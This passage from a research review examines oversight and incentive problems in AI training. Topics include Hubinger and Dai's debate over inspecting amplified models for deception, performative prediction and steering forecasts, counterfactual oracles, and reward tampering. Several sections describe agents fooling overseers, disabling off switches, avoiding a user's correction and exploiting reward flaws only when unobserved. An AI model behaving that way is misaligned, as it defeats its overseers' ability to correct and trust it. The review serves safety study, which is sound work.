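This doesn't guarantee that the overseer is as strong as the model, because the model may end up stronger than its target. Suppose a person needs an hour and a hundred calls to $X_i$ to compare two transit designs. From thousands of such comparisons, $X_{i+1}$ might learn regularities that let it reach the same verdicts in seconds. Given an hour, it could do things that its overseer can't. Hubinger thinks some compression like this is necessary, since the method would otherwise need too many resources to be competitive. In the 2018 runs, X was always less accurate than its overseer, which is encouraging, but answering questions about graphs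 is a different skill from hiding or finding a flaw. Even an overseer that is stronger overall could miss deception if hiding it is easier than detecting it.

A model that has become deceptive may start to hide it, so inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears. Hubinger suggests that it might be easier to check for myopia than for deception, because a model that ignores the consequences of its outputs has no reason to mislead an inspector for later gain. If the inspector can't understand the models well enough to pass any of them, training stops.

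### Faults that nobody planned

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, questioned this kind of inspection in an online discussion with Hubinger. The main hope was that the overseer would notice a planned attack, because it would be smarter than the model and see some of the model's reasoning. Dai argued that a model could learn to exploit the overseer without planning to. If a line of thought on an unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and gets a high score, training reinforces it. An inspector who searches the model's reasoning for bad intentions would find none, because the model never thought about the overseer.

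Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and replied that the inspector would need to know how each part of the model arose during training. Let $r$ be the smallest number of steps in which such a fault can develop. At step $i+r-1$, Amplify($X_i$) would inspect every version from $X_{i+1}$ to $X_{i+r-1}$, and if it found a fault developing, the developers would retrain from just before that point. For example, if $r = 5$ and the version at step 100 is sound, Amplify($X_{100}$) would inspect versions 101 to 104 at step 104, one step before a fault could fully develop.

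Dai found it strange that slower faults, which should be easier to catch, would give the overseer more versions to inspect. Hubinger answered that the overseer could use binary search, testing a version in the middle and narrowing down to the last one for which oversight still works. For 64 versions, that takes about six tests. The search assumes that once oversight fails it keeps failing, so it could miss a fault that comes and goes.

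Dai also asked what "looking for attacks" would involve and how to be sure that the overseer would catch them all. Hubinger called this the hard part and a very open question. He conceded that the scheme fails if training can easily produce a bad model that the overseer is confident in, but gave two reasons for hope. First, an unsure overseer does no harm, because the developers can retrain the model to be more transparent. Second, many natural attacks rely on the model knowing something its overseer doesn't, and Amplify(X) should know everything that X knows.

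Dai objected that ruling out one class of attack achieves little if others remain. Hubinger agreed, and hoped the overseer could eventually approve only models it could verify as transparent. That would cover attacks nobody had listed, but it requires a much better understanding of what transparent reasoning looks like inside a network.

Two of Hubinger's replies are also in tension. Amplify($X_{100}$) may have access to everything version 100 has learned, but it has to inspect version 104, which has had four more steps of training. The longer a fault takes to develop, the more the model can learn beyond what its inspector has access to.

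Hubinger and Dai also disagreed about how dangerous the training process itself is. Hubinger expected it to be much less intelligent than the model, so he worried more about attacks that the model plans, such as manipulating its own updates and making the result look like an accident of training. Dai replied that even an unintelligent process would eventually find every flaw in the overseer if it had enough computing power. Hubinger answered that it would do so slowly and continuously, so there would always be some earlier version of the model that could, with amplification, oversee the current one.

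Dai asked why we should expect future training methods to be so gradual. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if they weren't. Dai pointed out that people can sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and skip to the end, and that gradient descent with added pattern recognisers might do the same. In the inspection scheme, a jump like that means $r = 1$, so the list of versions from $X_{i+1}$ to $X_{i+r-1}$ is empty and there is no intermediate version to inspect before the fault is complete.

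Another gap exists early in training, because the overseer and the model are both weak and even a moderately clever training process could outdo them. Hubinger would rely at that stage on a person whose tools are good enough to understand simple models without help.

Dai was more optimistic about a setup in which X learns its answers by imitation and the only score it is trained to optimise comes from the inspection. If developers also train the answers by reinforcement learning, as Dai understood Christiano to intend, X can learn to exploit any flaw in the overseer's judgement of them. Hubinger shared this doubt.

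The way training uses the inspector's verdict affects which routes of influence stay open to the model. In a companion proposal, Hubinger adds the verdict to the training loss. Updates can then improve the verdict by making the model safer or by only making it look safer to the inspector, and the second is the output path again. He also considered using the verdict as a constraint, but decided against it because transparency is hard enough to achieve that training has to push strongly for it. A model with its own aims might also game the inspection whether or not training rewards that.

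The remaining option is to leave the inspector's verdict out of the loss and retrain until a version passes. Hubinger expected this to be too slow to compete, and it can also select faulty models that the inspector misses. If 20% of training runs produce a sound model, which always passes, and the inspector misses 10% of the faulty ones, about 29% of the models that pass are faulty. If only 2% of runs produce a sound model, that share rises to 83%, even with the same inspector and no model trying to fool it.

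### How old the copy should be

A copy from two thousand steps ago can't have a fault that developed in the last thousand, but it also lacks everything useful that the model has learned since. This drawback is severe in amplification because X starts out answering at random. If the copy were frozen at the start, X would never learn to compute permutation powers beyond squares and cubes. If the experimenters replaced the copy only after each full round of training, X would need four more rounds, reaching powers up to 7, 15, 31 and then 63.

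Recent work on language models includes some of the comparisons missing from the 2018 experiments. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as a worked example, and the student learns to match the teacher without it. The extra information makes a copy of the model temporarily better than the model itself, which is roughly what H does in amplification. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* that one model solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems alone and 100% when shown a suitable demonstration.

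They then compared three teachers. A frozen copy of the original model gave stable training but lower final performance, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. Using the student's current weights made training diverge, because small random changes fed back and grew. An averaged copy gave stable training and the best performance. The update treated the teacher's output as a constant in every case, so the divergence came only from the teacher using the student's current weights.

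Using the current weights as the teacher did even worse in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), where the teacher saw a consensus solution drawn from several of the model's own attempts. Within a handful of steps, the loss fell to zero because the teacher and student matched perfectly, but the model's output had lost all variety and was no longer useful. Using a frozen copy as the teacher avoided this collapse.

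Averaging isn't always the best choice, however. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared a frozen teacher with one that moved 5% of the way to the student at each update, and the frozen one did better. Training made the student more confident, which made the moving teacher more confident, which in turn reinforced the student's confidence, so answers became shorter and performance fell further. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), even an update rate of 1% harmed general ability while improving safety only marginally, and a rate of 5% caused both to collapse. Yet *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports stable training at rates up to 5%, with collapse only at larger ones.

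The results probably disagree because the teachers differed in how much they still needed to learn. In the multilingual work, the model already had the safeguards in some languages and the goal was to extend them to others, so updating the teacher could only damage them. Shenfeld and colleagues were teaching new skills, and a teacher that improved along with the student could teach more. Amplification resembles the second case, since its overseer has to improve for X to make progress. The 2018 average moved only 0.1% per batch, far more slowly than any of these, although rates aren't directly comparable across different models and tasks.

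An inspector may fail if the model it inspects is much more capable than it is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models a chain like Hubinger's, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one that then becomes the trusted system for the next step. It uses a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. At that gap, the estimated probability that oversight succeeds was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The estimates were lower still against stronger systems. These games test what an overseer can judge from outputs, whereas Hubinger's inspector could also look inside the model and would work with a person and several copies. Even so, the low estimates suggest that a large gap is risky.

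An inspector could reject everything it doesn't understand, but it would then also reject improvements that only the newer version can explain. More frequent inspections would narrow the gap in ability between the two versions, but the inspector would then have been through more of the same training. If X learns to write persuasive cost estimates in the same updates that teach it what makes an estimate misleading, no saved version will be able to recognize misleading estimates without also being able to write persuasive ones.

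## Training a predictor whose predictions change the outcome

In amplification, a model's influence on its training signal is hard to calculate because it passes through a person and several copies of the model. Forecasting is simpler. A model publishes a probability, people react to it, and the outcome becomes the label. If the event has probability $f(p)$ after a forecast of $p$, then $f$ describes the forecast's whole effect on the label.

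Suppose the event is a petrol shortage and $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$. If the model forecasts 0, there is a 20% chance of a shortage. If it forecasts 1, so many drivers fill up early that the chance rises to 80%. The loss is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if there is a shortage and 0 if there isn't.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of problem its standard form. One of their examples is a bank that suspects a loan applicant will default, charges a higher interest rate as a precaution, and so makes default more likely. Let $L(\theta,\phi)$ be the expected loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on the data that result from deploying a model with weights $\phi$. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that it induces itself:

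$$L(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}},\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) \le L(\theta,\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

A *performatively optimal* model is the best one when every candidate faces its own data:

$$L(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}},\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}) \le L(\theta,\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The first definition holds the data fixed while comparing models, so retraining a stable model on the data it produces returns the same model. Under the second, the data change with each model being compared, so a model can do well by producing data that are easy to predict.

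The petrol forecast shows how far apart the two can be. Its expected loss is

$$\big(p - f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big).$$

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures the spread of the outcome, which remains even if the forecast is exactly right.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Inaccuracy | Spread | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
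| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The stable forecast, 0.5, is also the only accurate one. The expected loss simplifies to $0.2 + 0.2p(1-p)$, so this forecast gets the worst score and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. Both are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they make the outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than their inaccuracy raises it.

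In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two ways of lowering the loss *learning* and *steering*. Suppose the model currently forecasts 0.5 and could switch to 0. On the current data, where half the weeks bring a shortage, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.50. Publishing that forecast would change the data and lower the loss to 0.20. In terms of learning alone, the switch would raise the loss, but steering would lower it by more.

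This problem affects every *strictly proper scoring rule*, not only squared error. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, such a rule gives the best average score only to a forecast that equals the true probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases with exactly one accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both optimal and accurate.

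The problem also remains when the forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome. With $f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p$, the accurate forecast is 0.4, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.2, which gives the event a 32% chance.

### How training reaches an accurate forecast

A forecast that equals the probability it produces is a fixed point of $f$. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, economists proved in 1954 that a fixed point exists whenever $f$ is continuous. The graph of $f$ is then a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the resulting probability. For a strictly proper score, the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable forecasts.

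*Repeated retraining* can find one. The developers publish a forecast, record what happens, fit a new forecast to the record and publish that. If the first petrol forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, each closing 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. The recorded outcomes stay fixed while a new forecast is fitted, just as the targets stay fixed between updates of a target network. Each new forecast fits the latest record better than the forecast it replaces. But once published, it has a higher expected loss than the previous forecast had when it was published. This loss rises from 0.20 to 0.232, then to 0.244, and approaches 0.25.

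Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be $\gamma$-strongly convex in the weights, meaning that it curves upwards at least at the rate $\gamma$. Its gradient must be $\beta$-smooth, so that it changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as the weights or the data. And the data must be $\varepsilon$-sensitive, so that changing the weights by some distance shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. If

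$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the petrol example $\gamma = \beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, so the factor is 0.6, as in the sequence above.

Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large wave is above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. No forecast can then be right. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining on a nearly identical problem alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

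The convexity condition is the problem for AI, since a neural network's loss is not usually convex in its weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives no guarantee when any of the conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the more natural assumption that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights.

The conditions for convergence are easier to state when the model outputs only a probability. The best forecast for outcomes recorded under $p$ is $f(p)$, so each retraining applies $f$ to the previous forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this converges from any starting point if a change in the forecast always changes $f$ by a smaller amount.

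#### Training with a stop-gradient

Instead of refitting completely, training can take small steps and treat $f(p)$ as a constant when computing each one. Under squared error, the step is then proportional to

$$2\big(f(p) - p\big),$$

which is zero only at a fixed point. For the petrol forecast this moves $p$ towards 0.5. Differentiating through $f$ as well would move it away. From a forecast of 0.4, training with the stop-gradient rises to 0.5, while training with the full derivative falls to 0.

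The guarantee holds only if training starts close enough to the fixed point and uses small enough steps. For events that either happen or don't, the slope of $f$ at the fixed point must also be below 1. With more than two possible outcomes, the condition is stricter and similar to $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, but applied only at the fixed point.

A slope far below zero does not prevent convergence in the two-outcome case. For example, if drivers use a traffic forecast to avoid jams, the jam rate might be $f(p) = 1-p$. Retraining from 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, but small steps lead to 0.5. Fitting each forecast to the data from all earlier rounds also leads to 0.5, because forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 produce jam rates of 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that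 using data from several earlier models makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems. This method is related to Polyak averaging, but it averages the data instead of the weights.

Ordinary online training has a stop-gradient built in. After the model publishes a forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$ is known, training differentiates $(p-y)^2$ with $y$ held constant at 0 or 1. The record doesn't show how $y$ would have responded to a different forecast, so the update can't account for that response.

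Other learning methods can recover this information from the same outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that tries different forecasts and makes the ones with good scores more likely. Forecasts near 0 and 1 score better in the petrol example, so the model learns to make them. Estimating a Q-value for each possible forecast and picking the best has the same result. Blocking the derivative of the target therefore removes the reward for steering only if training doesn't compare the scores of different published forecasts.

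#### No-regret learning

The last of the three results is about no-regret learners, which do at least as well as some benchmark in the long run. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the benchmark's, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero or below.

Oesterheld and colleagues choose a benchmark forecaster that is given the learner's published forecast and the probability it leads to, and then makes a private forecast. If the petrol model always publishes 0, the benchmark forecasts 0.2 and has an expected loss of 0.16, so the model has a regret of 0.04 in every round. If the model always publishes 0.5, the benchmark can't improve on it. They prove that average regret vanishes exactly when the average gap between the forecasts and the resulting probabilities vanishes, assuming that $f$ and the expected scores are continuous over the forecasts in use and that the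 variance of the scores is bounded. The forecasts needn't converge, and could keep switching between several fixed points.

The result depends on whether the benchmark's forecasts can affect outcomes. If they can, the benchmark is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. Publishing 0.5 then has a regret of 0.05 per round, because publishing 0 would have scored 0.20 instead of 0.25. Under this definition of regret, a no-regret learner has to choose its forecasts partly for their effect on the outcome.

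Treutlein and Hudson get a similar effect by spreading the influence over many forecasters. In their model of a prediction market, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. With the petrol function and squared error, a trader with 1% of the weight gains so little from steering the outcome that its equilibrium forecast is within 0.003 of the true chance. If every trader has this little weight, the market's forecast is also close to a fixed point.

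### Steering without a reward for it

When the petrol model starts with a forecast of 0 and is repeatedly retrained, the chance of a shortage rises from 20% to 50%. No update rewards the model for causing shortages, but retraining still makes them more likely because each model publishes a higher forecast than the last and the next one learns from the results. Someone who mainly wanted fewer shortages would have done better to keep publishing the inaccurate forecast of 0.

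Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that such a model collects give no reason to change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, treat convergence to stability as a failure. They show that a stable model can have the highest possible loss when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. The petrol example falls in this range, since its $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and the bounds are 0.5 and 1. They propose learning how the data respond to the model and then optimising the model while accounting for that response, which deliberately restores the incentive that a stop-gradient removes.

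Oesterheld and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, because they consider an optimal forecast dishonest if it misstates the probability. Which side is right depends on what the loss measures. If it measures something people want to reduce, such as the money a lender loses on bad loans, anticipating the response makes sense, though borrowers may disagree. If the forecaster's job is to inform people, a lower loss is worth little when it comes from making a shortage more certain.

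With several fixed points, accuracy isn't enough to settle the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The function is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Retraining from 0.58 leads to 0.1, and retraining from 0.62 leads to 0.9. Under squared error both have an expected loss of 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer the sound bank. The result depends on a small difference in where training began.

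A model that optimises its influence is worse for the bank here. Its best forecast is 1, which has an expected loss of only 0.054 because it makes a run about 95% likely. This supports Treutlein and Hudson's argument that forecasters trained with a stop-gradient are safer because they report accurate probabilities and nothing pushes them towards a particular fixed point. But the argument helps only if there is just one fixed point and it is safe, or if an arbitrary one is likely to be safe. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a capable system might influence outcomes in harmful ways while searching for a fixed point, and would rather use forecasters only to predict things they can't affect.

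### Removing the reward from the score

Another approach is to change the score so that it no longer rewards steering. In the petrol table, the whole benefit of forecasting 0 or 1 comes from the spread column. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the inaccuracy, $(p-f(p))^2$. A forecast of 0.5 then has a loss of 0, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have a loss of 0.04, so even a model that fully accounts for its influence should report 0.5.

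Nobody observes $f(p)$ directly, so the inaccuracy has to be estimated. Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for yes-or-no events, but it needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast. That is feasible for petrol shortages in many similar towns but impossible for a single election. The estimator would also give all three fixed points in the bank-run example the same perfect score.

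Changing the scoring rule is a more limited fix. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if there are two outcomes and a known limit on how steeply $f$ can change, one can choose a strictly proper rule that keeps the optimal forecast as close to the truth as one likes. However, such a rule penalizes equal errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives this guarantee.

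Forecasters can also avoid the feedback by predicting what will happen under each possible reaction. In the epidemic example, "a large wave without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever the government decides. But ordinary scoring covers only the forecast for the reaction that occurs. Suppose one treatment works half the time, another a quarter of the time, and a doctor picks the one with the higher forecast. If both forecasts are accurate, the doctor picks the first treatment and the expected loss is 0.25. If the model instead forecasts 20% for the first, the doctor picks the second, the false forecast is never tested, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

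*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses this by making two or more models compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game. An easier question helps a model's rivals as much as it helps the model, so the model gains nothing by steering the choice toward one. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to steer, even where the environment rewarded steering.

### Answers that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* breaks the link between the answer and its label. It is the coin-flip proposal from the first section, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, work out in detail. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. The unread case, an *erasure*, is rare, and an automatic system does the scoring. In all other episodes the oracle shuts down before people read its answer. If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the answer, $S$ a proper score and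 $I_E$ equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = I_E\, S(F, o).$$

The best answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. The answer can't change this average, so the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast. Unlike a stop-gradient, this works even if the oracle tries many answers and keeps the ones that score best.

Erasure makes the oracle accurate about what happens when nobody sees its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Suppose petrol shortages happen 30% of the time when there is no forecast. The oracle learns to predict 30%, but when people read that forecast, the chance rises to 38%.

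Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. During training, the error on unread predictions fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. Retraining on published predictions would have removed the error on them by raising the forecast for this company to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually 10.5, where the profit equals the forecast.

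Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings about future risks are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted harm, which makes the prediction wrong. For example, a health ministry can plan well with a forecast of how an epidemic would go if nobody had seen the forecast.

However, the oracle learns only from erased episodes, and its users can't use the answers from those episodes. If 1% of episodes end in erasure, collecting 5,000 training labels takes about 500,000 questions. Raising the erasure rate speeds up learning but makes more answers unusable. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this loss by erasing answers only in the model that the oracle plans with, but the answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without those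 answers.

It also limits which questions people can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer without showing it to anyone. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone will test the treatment even after an erasure. People must also avoid putting an erased question to a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict that they will, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts are possible again.

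Two of the five routes of influence remain open. An answer that corrupted the automatic scorer would still earn a reward during an erasure, so the action path is closed only if the scorer is secure. The weight path stays open when the same oracle answers a series of questions. If last month's published forecasts led drivers to keep their tanks full, the labels for this month's erased forecasts come from a petrol market that the oracle has already changed.

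## Planning and selection across several updates

An oracle's answers can change the petrol market and so affect its later scores. That effect changes what the oracle learns only if something in training connects the later scores to the earlier answers. An ordinary update usually does not, but an outer process that compares the later scores of many learners can, and so can an agent that plans ahead.

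### Learners that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues study *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender causes one when it drives some readers away or changes what the others want to read. The first snow also shifts the data for a crash predictor trained only on summer data, but that shift isn't auto-induced. Auto-induced shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. They are a problem when designers want better predictions and the learner makes its data easier to predict instead.

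A learner may ignore this incentive because training hides it or because the learner is too weak to work out how to follow it. To rule out the second explanation, Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the first number easier to predict at the next step.

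The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor was 0, so the agent was meant to defect, and frequent cooperation would show that training had revealed the incentive to give up reward now for more later.

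Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never made the sacrifice in either test. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the loss or the rewards. Its outer loop scored each learner only on the last step before each round of selection. With this addition, large populations often failed the tests, especially when selection was frequent.

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. A learner that has cooperated for several steps does better on its last step. But population-based training favoured cooperation even when it selected after every step, because a learner's current behaviour is a good indicator of what it did on the previous step.

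In one example, five cooperating learners each act in their own copy of the environment, and after every step a copy of the best scorer replaces the worst. If one learner switches to defection, it earns 0.5 and the outer loop copies it. At the next step the original defector earns −0.5, because its environment now contains a defection. The new defector also earns 0.5 once and then −0.5. Both then score below the remaining cooperators, who earn 0, so copies of cooperators gradually replace them.

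The same correlation can mislead Q-learning without any outer loop. Even at a discount factor of 0, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. When such an agent switches to defection, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 at every further step, so its estimate for defection soon falls and it switches back. In some runs, this was still happening after 50,000 steps. The researchers had to start the agents with an invented memory of a bad defection and a cooperative previous move. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but not that failures are common.

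### Selecting news recommenders

The third experiment is closer to a real product. A small neural network predicts which of ten types of article a visitor will click, and there are ten types of visitor. Visitors who like the top article become more likely to return, and all visitors become more interested in its topic. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own audience, and ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without. In the trials with selection, the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps and did not tune any settings.

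Every recommender changed its audience, because the researchers had designed the environment to make this happen. The audience typically shrank to a single type of visitor within a few hundred steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the audience's makeup and interests changed faster, and its interests changed more overall.

A more accurate recommender might change its audience more even without selection for doing so, so comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. The recommenders under selection caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. However, this pattern appeared in the simulation only when the audience began as a fairly even mix and visitors' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

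### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through a set of parallel environments in a fixed order. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an environment before the next round.

With swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Helping a rival is a disadvantage because the outer loop compares learners. Swapping reduced the sacrifices to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and it stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. It worked less well with ten learners and selection after every step, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

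Swapping failed for the news recommenders because, once their audiences had drifted apart, a recommender that suited one audience could be wrong for the next. In the runs without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning. In the runs with selection, it made no clear difference to how much the audiences changed. Swapping requires environments that stay interchangeable, but the learners' influence can make them diverge. A real news site also has only one audience, and its developers can't make 20 copies of it.

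Even when swapping works, it blocks only the selection path, and only for benefits that stay in the environment when the learner moves. A learner that could corrupt its own score counter, for instance, would keep that advantage after every move.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Hiding later consequences is no use for an agent whose job is to plan. In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the agent plan as far ahead as it likes, but change how it scores its plans. Let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises the rewards it will actually receive,

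$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

A *current-reward-function* agent instead scores every imagined future state with the settings it has now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals.

In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, honest work was worth 100 to the agent, and first pressing a button that doubled later rewards was worth 198. If the button works by changing the reward function, an agent that judges plans by its present reward function still counts each later step of work as 1. Pressing the button is worth only $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, because it wastes a step. But if the button fed false camera images to the reward function, the present function would score those images as highly as real work, so this design removes only part of the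 action path.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated agent that is meant to collect diamonds. Its reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds by mistake. A user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the reward function by standing on certain floor tiles. An ordinary agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. A current-reward-function agent gains nothing from the tiles, but its behaviour towards the user depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

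Suppose ten steps remain, and each step spent collecting rocks is worth 1 under the current reward function. The agent can reach the rocks in one step by passing the user or in three steps by going around. If it assumes it will keep collecting rocks either way, the short route is worth 9 and the long one 7, so it passes the user, who corrects it, and it then collects diamonds. If it foresees that the correction will make it stop collecting rocks, the short route is worth 0 and the long one is still worth 7, so it avoids the user.

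In a causal influence diagram, the foreseeing agent's present action affects the next reward function, which affects its next action and, through it, a state the agent cares about now. The other agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions, which removes the link from the next reward function to the next action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had already drawn the same distinction between "realistic" agents, which resist modification, and "ignorant" ones.

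The result for agents that ignore future changes to their reward function rests on two assumptions. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not its own later settings. The first can fail if other people can read the function, because the agent may then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For an agent that foresees such changes, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. This lets them show that the agent's only instrumental goal for the function is to preserve it.

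### What ignoring future changes costs

An agent that ignores future changes won't resist a correction, but it also won't protect itself against damage. Langlois and Everitt (2021) demonstrated both effects with the same algorithms in their paper *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In one small simulated world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. Q-learning left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Evolution strategies, which select policies by the total reward they earn, disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

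Q-learning behaves this way because its target uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent will be free to take it. Langlois and Everitt proved that, with a table of values and enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the best behaviour for a world without interventions. The failures in the prisoner's dilemma don't contradict this result, because their proof requires the agent to see the full state, and Krueger and colleagues' agent couldn't see its previous move.

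A third environment shows why selecting policies on total reward is risky. A supervisor first runs the agent's policy in a simulation, and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies found a policy that did the simulated task as intended but exploited the flaw in the real one. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both and earned less reward, but the supervisor could see the problem.

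Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, applied the idea of judging changes by present values to training updates. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behavior with its present reward model and value estimates. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

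In seven simulated tasks, ordinary learners exploited flaws the researchers had planted, while agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. One task was a version of the rocks and diamonds world with a switch that raises the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to 10. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploitation, because the agent's behaviour changes only once its value estimates favour the exploit, and by then the evaluator favours it too. The two copies have to train for many updates before the present evaluator can assess the behaviour that the new experience produces.

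The check needs some early experience without exploits. Without any, it did no better than ordinary training. It also shares the foreseeing agent's weakness, because it evaluates every change to the current values using those same values. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the early experience had wrongly rewarded rocks, the check might well have rejected the user's correction.

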